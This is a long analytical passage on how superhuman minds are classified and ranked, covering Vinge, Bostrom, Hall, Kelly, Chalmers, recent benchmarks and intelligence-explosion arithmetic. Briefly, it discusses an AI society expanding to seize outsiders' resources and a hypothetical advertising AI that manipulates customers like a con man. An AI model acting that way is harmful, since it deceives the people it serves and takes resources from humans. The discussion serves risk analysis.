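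Vinge also mentions that a mind that never grows would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person after a few thousand years. This limit doesn't depend on how hard the ideas are. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would reach it within a few calendar years.

### A thousand years of thought in one year

If engineers ran a capable researcher's mind a thousand times faster than normal and gave it a library and equally fast writing tools, it would do a thousand years of thinking every calendar year.

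The fast mind would quickly solve problems that need only thought, if a human could solve them at all. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the fast mind would do that much work in two and a half days. It could also settle some questions about the physical world, because people have often collected more data than they have understood. Kepler, for example, used Tycho Brahe's existing observations to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse.

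Speed helps less with blind search through possibilities. Each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys to try, so a thousandfold speed-up lets the searcher break a key only about ten digits longer in the same time. The time needed to solve many planning and design problems grows roughly this way with their size when no cleverer method is available.

Experiments set a different limit. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend four of those years thinking and six waiting for patients to respond. If the fast mind takes over all the thinking, the four years shrink to a day and a half, but the six years remain. The project becomes less than twice as fast, and even an infinitely fast mind would save only another day and a half. To the fast mind, the six years of waiting would feel like six thousand, and an hour-long calculation on an ordinary computer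 would feel like six weeks.

With so much time to prepare, the mind could shorten the six years somewhat by choosing more informative experiments, running many side by side, or replacing some with simulations. But a simulation is limited by the knowledge built into it. A researcher who doesn't know how a drug affects the liver cannot find out by simulating a liver that leaves the effect out.

The same calculation applies to takeoff. In a talk, Vinge (2005) called a takeoff "hard" if the transition took perhaps less than a hundred hours, and "soft" if it took years. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would do about eleven years of thinking in a hundred hours. In that time it may be able to rewrite a great deal of software but not build a chip factory.

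### Bostrom's three forms

Nick Bostrom turned Vinge's two sorts of superhuman mind into three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence is a system "that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means by several factors of ten. A simulated brain running at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom adds that it could watch a teacup fall for several hours, although a one-metre fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. At a millionfold speed-up, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as a flight there does now, so fast minds that work together would want to be in the same building.

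A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies and countries already solve problems that no member could solve alone, but they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence must outstrip, so the threshold rises as they improve. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and Bostrom suggests that on this basis alone modern humanity could seem close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. The programmer Damien Sullivan went further in one of the emails by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), arguing that companies are already superhuman intelligences. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one.

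Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius of Einstein's rank, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and he expects new ideas to appear very quickly. This seems too optimistic. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, since scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. A physicist who works on graphene replied that researchers do the easy experiments first, and that each of his own had been much harder than the last.

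The estimate is rough because it comes from a forum comment and depends on which advances count as significant. Of the two explanations, crowding would hold back MegaEarth but not a single fast mind, which has no colleagues to keep up with, while a shortage of easy discoveries would slow both.

The third form, quality superintelligence, is closest to Vinge's strong superhumanity. Bostrom defines it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", by a margin at least as large as that between humans and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. He also provides some of the evidence missing from Vinge's thought experiment about the fast dog. Elephant and whale brains probably have more computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of these animals can do what a small band of hunter-gatherers can. They must therefore lack something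 other than computing power or numbers.

Bostrom also uses the example of congenital amusia, a condition in which people of otherwise normal ability cannot recognise or hum simple tunes. Thinking faster would not cure them, because they lack some specialised circuitry. Bostrom infers that there may be talents that no human has and whose absence we would not notice. Yet a person with amusia can measure pitch with an instrument and learn harmony from a textbook. Lacking a faculty may make a task slow and awkward rather than impossible, in which case speed would partly compensate.

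### Why the three forms are not tiers

*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. Baking more cakes isn't a higher level of baking than baking faster, and a mind could belong to all three forms at once.

Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do as it is, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building something else. He claims that any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reach is equal. Humanity's indirect reach is equal too if we can eventually build at least one of them, though the three could produce one another sooner than we could produce the first.

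This claim is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out how long the building takes. If a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's needed a century of thought to design a quality superintelligence, it would finish in five weeks, but if it also needed ten years of experiments, people would have ten years' notice. The claim would fail if Lem's Golem were right that some steps up in intelligence can be worked out only by a mind already above them. Bostrom gives no argument against such a barrier at this point.

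Bostrom thinks there may be no definite ordering by direct reach, since much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how clever the clever one is. Other things being equal, speed suits a long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective suits work that divides into separate parts or needs many points of view. A chain of shops may be much better than any one clerk at planning how to prevent theft, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that the chain reacts no faster than the clerk when somebody walks out with a packet of chewing gum.

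Readers still rank the forms, and Bostrom gives them some encouragement. He writes that "in some vague sense" quality superintelligence would be the most capable, because it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the direct reach of the other two. He notes that one genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and that an office full of hacks could probably not have produced its equal. *Superintelligence 5* adds a reason to rank speed above collectives, because a fast enough mind could do each member's work in turn without the overhead of communicating. Groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind might also vary its approach from hour to hour. Together, these arguments rank collective superintelligence lowest, speed next and quality highest. But this order holds only for systems of comparable size, and nobody has said how many extra copies of a mind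 equal a given gain in quality.

Bostrom does set out tiers in his account of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, the next set of reading-group notes, summarises them. Machine intelligence passes the human level and later a crossover, where the AI itself provides most of the input to its further growth. One system then becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and beyond that comes "strong superintelligence". The term is easy to confuse with Vinge's "strong superhumanity", which describes the kind of mind rather than how much it can do.

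| Term | What it requires | Would one much faster human-like mind qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak superhumanity (Vinge) | Human-like thought at high speed | Yes |
| Strong superhumanity (Vinge) | More than extra speed | No |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Everything a human intellect can do, several factors of ten faster | Yes |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system | No, though a large group of them might |
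| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | At least human speed and vastly better thinking | No |
| Strong superintelligence (Bostrom) | Ability beyond that of human civilisation as a whole | Perhaps, if it were fast enough |

The last row matters for risk because a system could outdo the whole of humanity even if a patient person could follow its every thought. A mind with a truly new form of thought, on the other hand, might be slow, solitary and less capable than a large company.

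### A faster society from inside and outside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual world of intelligent programs, perhaps beginning with simulated humans, that runs on ever faster computers. If everything in that world speeds up by the same factor, its inhabitants notice no change within it, because their clocks and neighbours have sped up too. They could discover the change only by observing the outside world, where the rest of us would seem to slow down.

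According to Hutter, people outside could at first record what happened and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later, their recording equipment would fail to keep up, leaving them with only coarse statistics, like physicists watching a black hole from a safe distance. He doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, he argues, whether one has happened depends on what speeds up.

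Counting results would help separate the possibilities. Suppose the virtual society proves ten important theorems per year of its own time. If, after a thousandfold speed-up, it still proves ten per year of its own time, outsiders receive ten thousand a year, but only the society's speed has improved. If its own yearly count rises to fifty, something besides speed has improved, though that might be its accumulated knowledge or its population rather than the quality of its minds.

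Hutter gives a second reason why outsiders would lose track. An efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to an eavesdropper who can't decompress it. But insiders could show outsiders how to decompress it, and Hutter expects that they might feed outsiders information at a digestible rate. Speed alone makes a society hard to follow mainly because so much happens in it. It would take a thousand watchers at any moment to follow one person sped up a thousandfold in slow motion, and a billion to follow a million such people. The watchers would still understand each scene, which they might not if the minds were different in kind.

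Whether outsiders would be safe depends on where the extra computing comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the society converts a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders can only watch. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers, so it competes with outsiders for resources, and they will soon have nowhere to flee. This danger comes from expansion, which minds of human quality could carry out.

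### Hanson's debate with Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a public examination of Vinge's ideas. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and two weeks of open email discussion followed.

Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but defended only the milder claim that their progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hal Finney, another participant, thought some prediction would be possible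 even if we were like insects compared with superhumans. In an email in the collection by Finney and colleagues, he observed that butterflies avoid people and cockroaches thrive in human houses, so both get the few facts about humans that matter to them roughly right.

Vinge also suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would make decisions using extraordinarily good intuitions, which would come from a vast amount of processing it was unaware of. It might be pleasant and easy to talk to. But even if it wanted to explain its best ideas to an intelligent listener, it might be unable to, because it would not know where they came from.

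The philosopher Max More doubted that weak superhumanity would lead quickly to strong. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. He saw no reason for faster thinkers to succeed without better ideas about intelligence. But cognitive scientists cannot edit a living brain and test a hundred variants in a week, as they could with a mind made of software. And if humans would need three centuries to find the missing ideas, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster could find them in about four months, if it didn't have to wait for experiments.

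Vinge replied that progress might stall if the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If every tenfold increase in power brought one step of improvement, a thousandfold increase would bring only three. Vinge left open whether this was true, but proposed a way to tell. He would bet on a stall if builders of large systems kept to deterministic engineering, and would expect a singularity if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology. AI developers have since turned to such methods, training neural networks whose workings nobody wrote by hand.

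By then Hanson thought the main disagreement was about time. In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that vast changes are possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge reasoned that natural selection tests ideas only in the world itself, that people test them thousands of times faster in their heads, and that machines will be faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become enormously faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

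The long acceleration shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, but not that faster brains would make no difference. The record of computers is harder for Vinge to explain. In the emails he and his colleagues wrote, Finney answered that computers still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. That is plausible, and it resembles the drug example with the roles reversed, since faster arithmetic achieved little while people still did the rest of the thinking at the old pace. But once machines do all the thinking, experiments and factories would limit the pace of progress, and Vinge never estimated by how much. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

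## Hall and Kelly: sorting minds by how they differ from ours

Vinge and Bostrom classified superhuman minds by what makes them more capable than people. In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall also considered how closely a machine's mind might resemble a human one. He named the kinds by adding six Greek prefixes to the word "human".

| Term | Sense of the prefix | What Hall means by it | His example |
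|---|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Below, or subject to | Less able than people and under their authority | Most of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots |
| Diahuman | Through, across | A period in which AI abilities cross the human range | AI in 2007, which he thought was just entering it |
| Parahuman | Alongside | Works with people, using detailed theories of how they think | The sociable robots of Cynthia Breazeal at MIT |
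| Allohuman | Other | Has senses, motives or ways of communicating unlike ours | Mr Spock, or an intelligent ant |
| Epihuman | Upon, after | Just above the best individuals, in a range continuous with theirs | A thousand very bright people working on one project |
| Hyperhuman | Over, above | As productive as the whole human race | A thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated |

"Diahuman" describes a period and applies only loosely to a machine. Hall avoided "human-equivalent" because AI does not reach the human level in everything at once. In 2007, computers already beat everyone at chess but lagged well behind people at reading and writing.

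To picture an epihuman AI, Hall suggests imagining the ten smartest people you know, without their egos and each copied a hundred times, or one very bright person with a thousand times as long for every task. Bostrom would call the first a collective and the second a fast mind, but Hall treats them as interchangeable. Hall expects the fast version within ten years of the first human-level AI that can learn, because computers of the same price would by then run a thousand times faster. That assumes speed doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be only 32-fold.

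Hall estimated that about a thousand top people were then working on the core problems of AI. An epihuman AI could therefore improve itself about as fast as the field was already advancing, so surpassing every individual would not set off the explosion that Good expected. Only a hyperhuman AI would improve itself much faster than people could. This holds only while epihuman machines are few or work separately, because Hall describes a hyperhuman AI as a thousand of them working closely together.

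### Rank and resemblance

The prefixes hypo, dia, epi and hyper mark rank. Hall states that the other two, para and allo, imply no particular level of ability. A talking toy and a machine that runs a country's schools could both be parahuman, and an allohuman mind might be less intelligent than a dog or more intelligent than any human. The scheme therefore has two dimensions, and a mind needs a label from each.

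"Hypohuman" also covers authority, which is separate from ability. A machine might be far more able than its owners and still obey them, while a computer virus is less able than any person but is not under anyone's control.

Hall contrasts parahuman with allohuman minds, but one mind could be both. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity (acting as people do on tasks that need intelligence) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms). Hall worries about a parahuman advertising AI that knows exactly how to win each customer's trust, like a personal con man. It would have to be outwardly familiar, but its inner workings could be so foreign to us that it would also be allohuman.

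Hall expects the distinction between parahuman and allohuman to matter less and less, whereas Lem's Golem thought that minds become more foreign as they rise. Hall's reason is that advanced AIs will learn whatever they need to deal with people, just as people learn to read and, with practice, read much faster than they can talk. He also believes people could understand any single thing a hyperhuman AI did, although there would be too much for them to take in, much as most phone owners know that batteries run down but not how a transistor works.

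The argument from reading is about skills, but Hall thinks motives and communication will probably make up most of the difference between allohuman minds and ours. A machine can learn all about human motives without coming to share them, so it might come to converse with us easily and still act on motives foreign to ours.

### Kelly's unordered list

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, did not rank minds. In *A Taxonomy of Minds*, on his blog The Technium, he lists 29 kinds of mind and warns that they are in no order and may contradict one another. They include a very fast human mind, a general intelligence without self-awareness, a slow mind spread over great distances, and a "guardian angel" that exists to enhance one person's mind and is useless to anyone else. A mind could fit several of these entries at once, so they work more like tags than like a biological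 taxonomy, which gives each species a single place.

Kelly also assumes that minds face trade-offs, so a mind that is better in some respects will be worse in others. His list still includes a short ranking: minds that can imagine a greater mind, minds that can create one, and minds that can create one that itself creates a greater one. In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, also on The Technium, Kelly says that nobody knows whether humans are clever enough to design a mind greater than their own. He adds a type of mind that cannot design a greater mind but can set up conditions in which one emerges. Lem's "black box" is an example of this approach, and training a neural network arguably is too.

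The same essay replaces the ladder with a landscape of hills. A mind that improves itself in small steps climbs the hill it is on. At the top, every small change makes it worse, even if there is a higher hill across the valley. So a weaker but more flexible mind might get further than a stronger one. Lem's Golem also warned of dead ends, but Kelly's landscape doesn't depend on fixed levels.

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, went further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He challenged people who see intelligence as a ladder to rank eight animals on it, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and argued that science has no measure for doing so. He expects AI to produce "extra-human" minds, which would be outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

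Kelly later compared intelligence to water, which people thought was an element until they learned to split it. For The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he had ChatGPT list 49 candidate elements of thought, though he suspects that many overlap and others are missing. The comparison alone doesn't show that minds are hard to rank, because a compound can still come in larger and smaller amounts. Ranking becomes difficult only when minds contain the elements in different proportions.

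### What an error or a high score can show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of this argument. They reject the linear model, which ranks all minds along one line and has AI pass through human-level general intelligence on its way from narrow skills to superintelligence. On that model, human-level intelligence is like the three-quarter mark on a mountain, which a climber must pass on any route to the summit. They reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

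In their own nonlinear model, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate that a machine has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally reasonable weights could produce a very different number.

The two models imply different things about the same mistake. Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, an error no human would make. If intelligence is a single line, the error puts the program far below us. On the nonlinear model, it shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on images that look normal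 to people but fool such programs. The programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people cannot see.

An excellent IQ result shows that a machine is generally more intelligent than most people only on the linear model. How well one result predicts others depends on how strongly the abilities correlate among machines, which researchers can measure. On either model, a machine that blundered on a hundred unrelated tasks would lack general intelligence, and a single blind spot can be reason enough not to let a machine drive.

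### Minds with no order between them

We can state the objection to ladders exactly using what mathematicians call a partial order. Suppose we describe each mind by a list of scores, one for each ability. Mind A outranks mind B if A scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. If each mind scores higher on a different ability, neither outranks the other, and they are not equal either.

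Kelly's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), published on The Technium, describes three abilities: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. The example below uses these abilities with made-up scores.

| Mind | Knowledge | World sense | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Older model | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Newer model | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The newer model outranks the older one because it is ahead in every column. The person is behind both models on knowledge but ahead of both on the other two abilities, so the person doesn't rank above or below either model.

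The person's rank depends on how the scores are weighted. With equal weights, the person comes first with 18, the newer model second with 17 and the older one last with 13. If knowledge counts double, the newer model comes first with 27, ahead of the person with 23 and the older model with 22. If it counts triple, the person comes last. The newer model beats the older one with any positive weights. A partial order keeps exactly those comparisons that do not depend on the weights, while the Legg-Hutter measure gives every mind a single number by fixing the weights in advance.

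The longer the list of abilities, the fewer pairs of minds can be ranked. If a coin toss decided which of two minds was better at each of three abilities, one mind would win all three tosses a quarter of the time. The chance of one mind winning every toss falls to 1 in 512 with ten abilities, and to about 1 in 280 trillion with Kelly's 49 elements. Real abilities are less independent than coin tosses, since more data and computing power improve many of them together. A single ranking may therefore work quite well for successive models of one design, but much less well for comparing any of them with people.

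### Uneven machines in 2026

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe how uneven machines' abilities are. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he contrasted machines with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

Vision is one example. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, wrote 85 problems that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as tracing one rope through a tangle or counting the fields in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85, the most of any model they tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, solved three. Systems that could write and run their own image-analysis programs did better,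 solving between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues chose the problems to expose a weakness they suspected, so the scores measure how deep this gap was, not how common such gaps are. Both companies have since released newer models. Other tests have found similar gaps, however. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. In another test, 42 of 53 models advised a driver to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car had to get there too.

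The gaps change as models improve. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, tried out a later Anthropic model. The model turned a tiny keyboard into a games console without any public instructions, and wrote a research paper that he thought better than most second-year doctoral students could manage. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model met every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick concluded that the remaining gaps were less in accuracy than in taste and judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet struggled to work out what the user wanted. These are two users' impressions, but a broader test had similar results. It gave models work projects that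 would take weeks, with the evidence scattered over thousands of files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerged only from combining several sources. Claude Fable 5 came first, but satisfied every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

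It may be impossible to rank people and machines even on a single ability. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that AI results on coding tasks fit a constant risk of failure for each hour of work, measured by how long a person would take. On that pattern, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 32-hour ones. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), the tasks people complete 80 per cent of the time are only 4 per cent as long as those they complete half the time, whereas a constant risk would make the figure 32 per cent. Beyond that point, people's success rate falls more slowly than it would under a constant risk. If a person and a machine each completed half of all 16-hour tasks, the machine would be more reliable on shorter tasks and the person on longer ones.

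### Better at everything

The phrase "smarter than humans" still has meaning, because a machine that beat people on every item of the list would be above us whatever weights anyone chose. Kelly can deny that such a machine will exist, but that prediction needs evidence.

Kelly's evidence is that designers cannot optimise everything at once. That is true of the best possible designs, but people are not the best possible design for most tasks. A modern car is faster, safer and more economical than a car from 1950, although its engineers also faced trade-offs. Kelly replies that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a machine that combined a crane, a racing car and a sewing machine would be a poor version of each, while programs are much easier to combine.

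Mollick discusses the same question in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, describing a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays where it is and the jagged edge of AI moves outwards until it covers everything people can do. Mollick thinks some gaps may persist, especially the inability to form lasting memories of new tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds work differently from machines. Pueyo's picture has some support so far, since machines are now good at reading and writing, which Hall gave as examples of what they could not yet do well. But a detailed enough list of abilities will probably include some task that people still do better, so whether a machine has passed us "on every item" depends on how finely the list divides abilities.

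A partial order also gives people little protection from machines. Kelly uses his argument to dismiss the fear of an AI takeover as a myth, yet he notes that squirrels, like the nutcracker, remember hiding places far better than any human. People therefore do not outrank squirrels when every ability is compared, but they still decide whether to cut down the squirrels' woods. Likewise, a machine that cannot trace a rope through a tangle might still be dangerous because it is better than anyone at breaking into computers.

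### Outranking organisations

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, define superintelligence as being better at everything, but compare the AI with organisations. In their economic model, each worker, human or AI, has a profile made up of a score for every skill and a score for coordination, which is how well they work with others. A firm's profile is the average of its workers' profiles. An AI is superintelligent if it outranks every profile that a firm of humans could have.

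Their example shows why organisations matter. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. The model combines the two skills with a harmonic mean, a type of average that is pulled down sharply by low scores, so a coder or writer working alone scores 1.8 overall. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and scores 5 per member. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would therefore beat each of these people individually but lose to a team of them, other things being equal.

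In effect, the definition requires the AI to match the best human specialist at every skill. A firm made up entirely of coders averages 9 at coding, and one made up entirely of writers averages 9 at writing. To outrank both, the AI must score at least 9 on both skills, although no human firm in the example averages more than 5 on both at once. An AI that scored 6 on each would be worth more per worker than any mixture of these people, but it would not qualify.

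A superintelligent AI must also match the best human coordinator, who scores 0.97. In their example, though not in their general definition, Imas and colleagues also require a coordination score above 1, above which output per worker keeps rising however large the firm grows. An AI with skills of 12 and 12 and coordination of 0.98 would be superintelligent by the general definition but not by the standard in the example.

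Average scores don't account for the size of a group. A single copy of a superintelligent AI might achieve less than a company of ten thousand people, but firms in the model can run as many copies as they can pay for. The general definitions also don't cover AIs with very uneven abilities. An AI that scored 12 at coding and 0.5 at writing, with ordinary coordination, would be outside the human range but not above it.

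People do not become useless as soon as they are outranked. In the example, all twelve coders and writers still have jobs just after superintelligence arrives, because each copy of the AI costs money to run. But their pay falls from 4.15 to 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 they would get by staying out of production. Both human coordinators lose their jobs. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

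### Judging minds by how fast they learn

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose judging machines by how quickly they learn. A superhuman adaptable intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

The proposal starts from the claim that people are not general intelligences either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers play much better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The dispute over Vinge's fast dog also concerned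 the difference between what a mind can do in principle and what it can do in a lifetime.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI should specialise, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about have a good deal in common, so the theorems don't rule out one system outdoing people at all of those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system can direct each task to a specialised part of itself, so one mind might fold both proteins and laundry.

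Learning speed captures something that a list of present abilities misses. Getting only three of 85 problems right would matter little if the machine could learn to solve the other 82 overnight. Kelly complained in February 2026 that ChatGPT forgets a user's corrections by the next conversation, so a model with excellent scores might still rank low as a learner.

Ranking machines by how fast they learn still requires someone to decide how much each task matters. One machine might learn chemistry in a day and carpentry in a year, while another does the reverse. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", and leave it to others to define the word.

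## Chalmers: the steps from AI to AI+ to AI++

Kelly's list of minds included a short ranking by whether a mind can create one greater than itself. Chalmers based his whole scale on that ability. He wanted to state Good's argument for an intelligence explosion so that people could accept or reject each premise separately, and he needed names for the stages.

Chalmers's scale has three tiers. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

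The thresholds for AI and AI+ need only a ranking of minds, but the threshold for AI++ compares two gaps, so it needs a measure of the distance between minds. As with the earlier neuron counts, the result depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. Adding the difference between mouse and human to the human count gives a mind with twice as many neurons as ours, while applying the ratio again gives one with about 1,200 times as many. Chalmers also mentions a simpler threshold, a fixed multiple of human intelligence such as 100.

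After Chalmers presented the argument in a 2009 talk, a philosopher in the audience complained that he had never defined AI, AI+ and AI++. The published definitions resolve most of that complaint, though the threshold for AI++ is still vague.

### The argument and its exceptions

In outline, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
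4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest.

The same critic thought this proviso reduced the argument to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers meant something narrower by "defeater". If machines had everything they needed and tried hard to design better machines, but could not, no defeater would be present and the argument would be wrong. He admits that shortages of resources are a borderline case, because they might either stop a system from using an ability or mean that it never had the ability.

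Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so the premise doesn't require the simulation to be conscious. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom replied that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, and that only observers on those planets could draw the inference. In his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. He had put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half.

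The second premise depends on how people first make AI. A method is "extendible" if improving it yields a more intelligent system. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible, but biological reproduction and brain simulation are not. Getting better at reproduction does not produce more intelligent children, and a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. The premise needs only a small extension, enough to produce a system more intelligent than the cleverest person.

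### From one generation to the next

The third premise covers by far the largest increase in intelligence. Chalmers labels the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system in the series must be created by the previous one and be at least δ more intelligent than it.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a team of people builds AI₁, which is δ more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than anything the team could build. Since the team could build AI₁, AI₂ is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design a still more intelligent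 AI₃, and so on.

This is a proof by mathematical induction, which needs a first case and a rule that leads from each case to the next. Chalmers points out that the argument still works if the thesis holds for only one family of designs and for only a hundred generations, provided that a hundred steps are enough to reach AI++.

Chalmers reports a parody of the argument, offered by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit how far training can take them. The argument about machines has the same form, so it has to rest on some fact about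 designing machines that is not true of teaching.

### Gains that add up and gains that run out

Suppose AI₀ has an intelligence of 100 and the first machine is 10 per cent better. What follows depends on the later gains.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve: 10%, 5%, 2.5%… | Gains shrink more slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 116 | 116 |
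| 5 | 161 | 121 | 125 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 | 156 |

With constant gains, the machines improve without limit and pass 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation, but if each gain is half the previous one, they never get more than about 21 per cent above the start. Minds a hundred times as intelligent might still be possible in the second case, but this process would never produce one, so the existence of a higher tier does not show that anyone will reach it.

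The last column illustrates a point from Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that gains can shrink at every step and still add up without limit. In this example, the gain in the nth generation is 10 per cent divided by n. The total eventually passes any level, but growth without limit can still be too slow to matter in practice. Here, doubling takes about 620 generations, and a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion.

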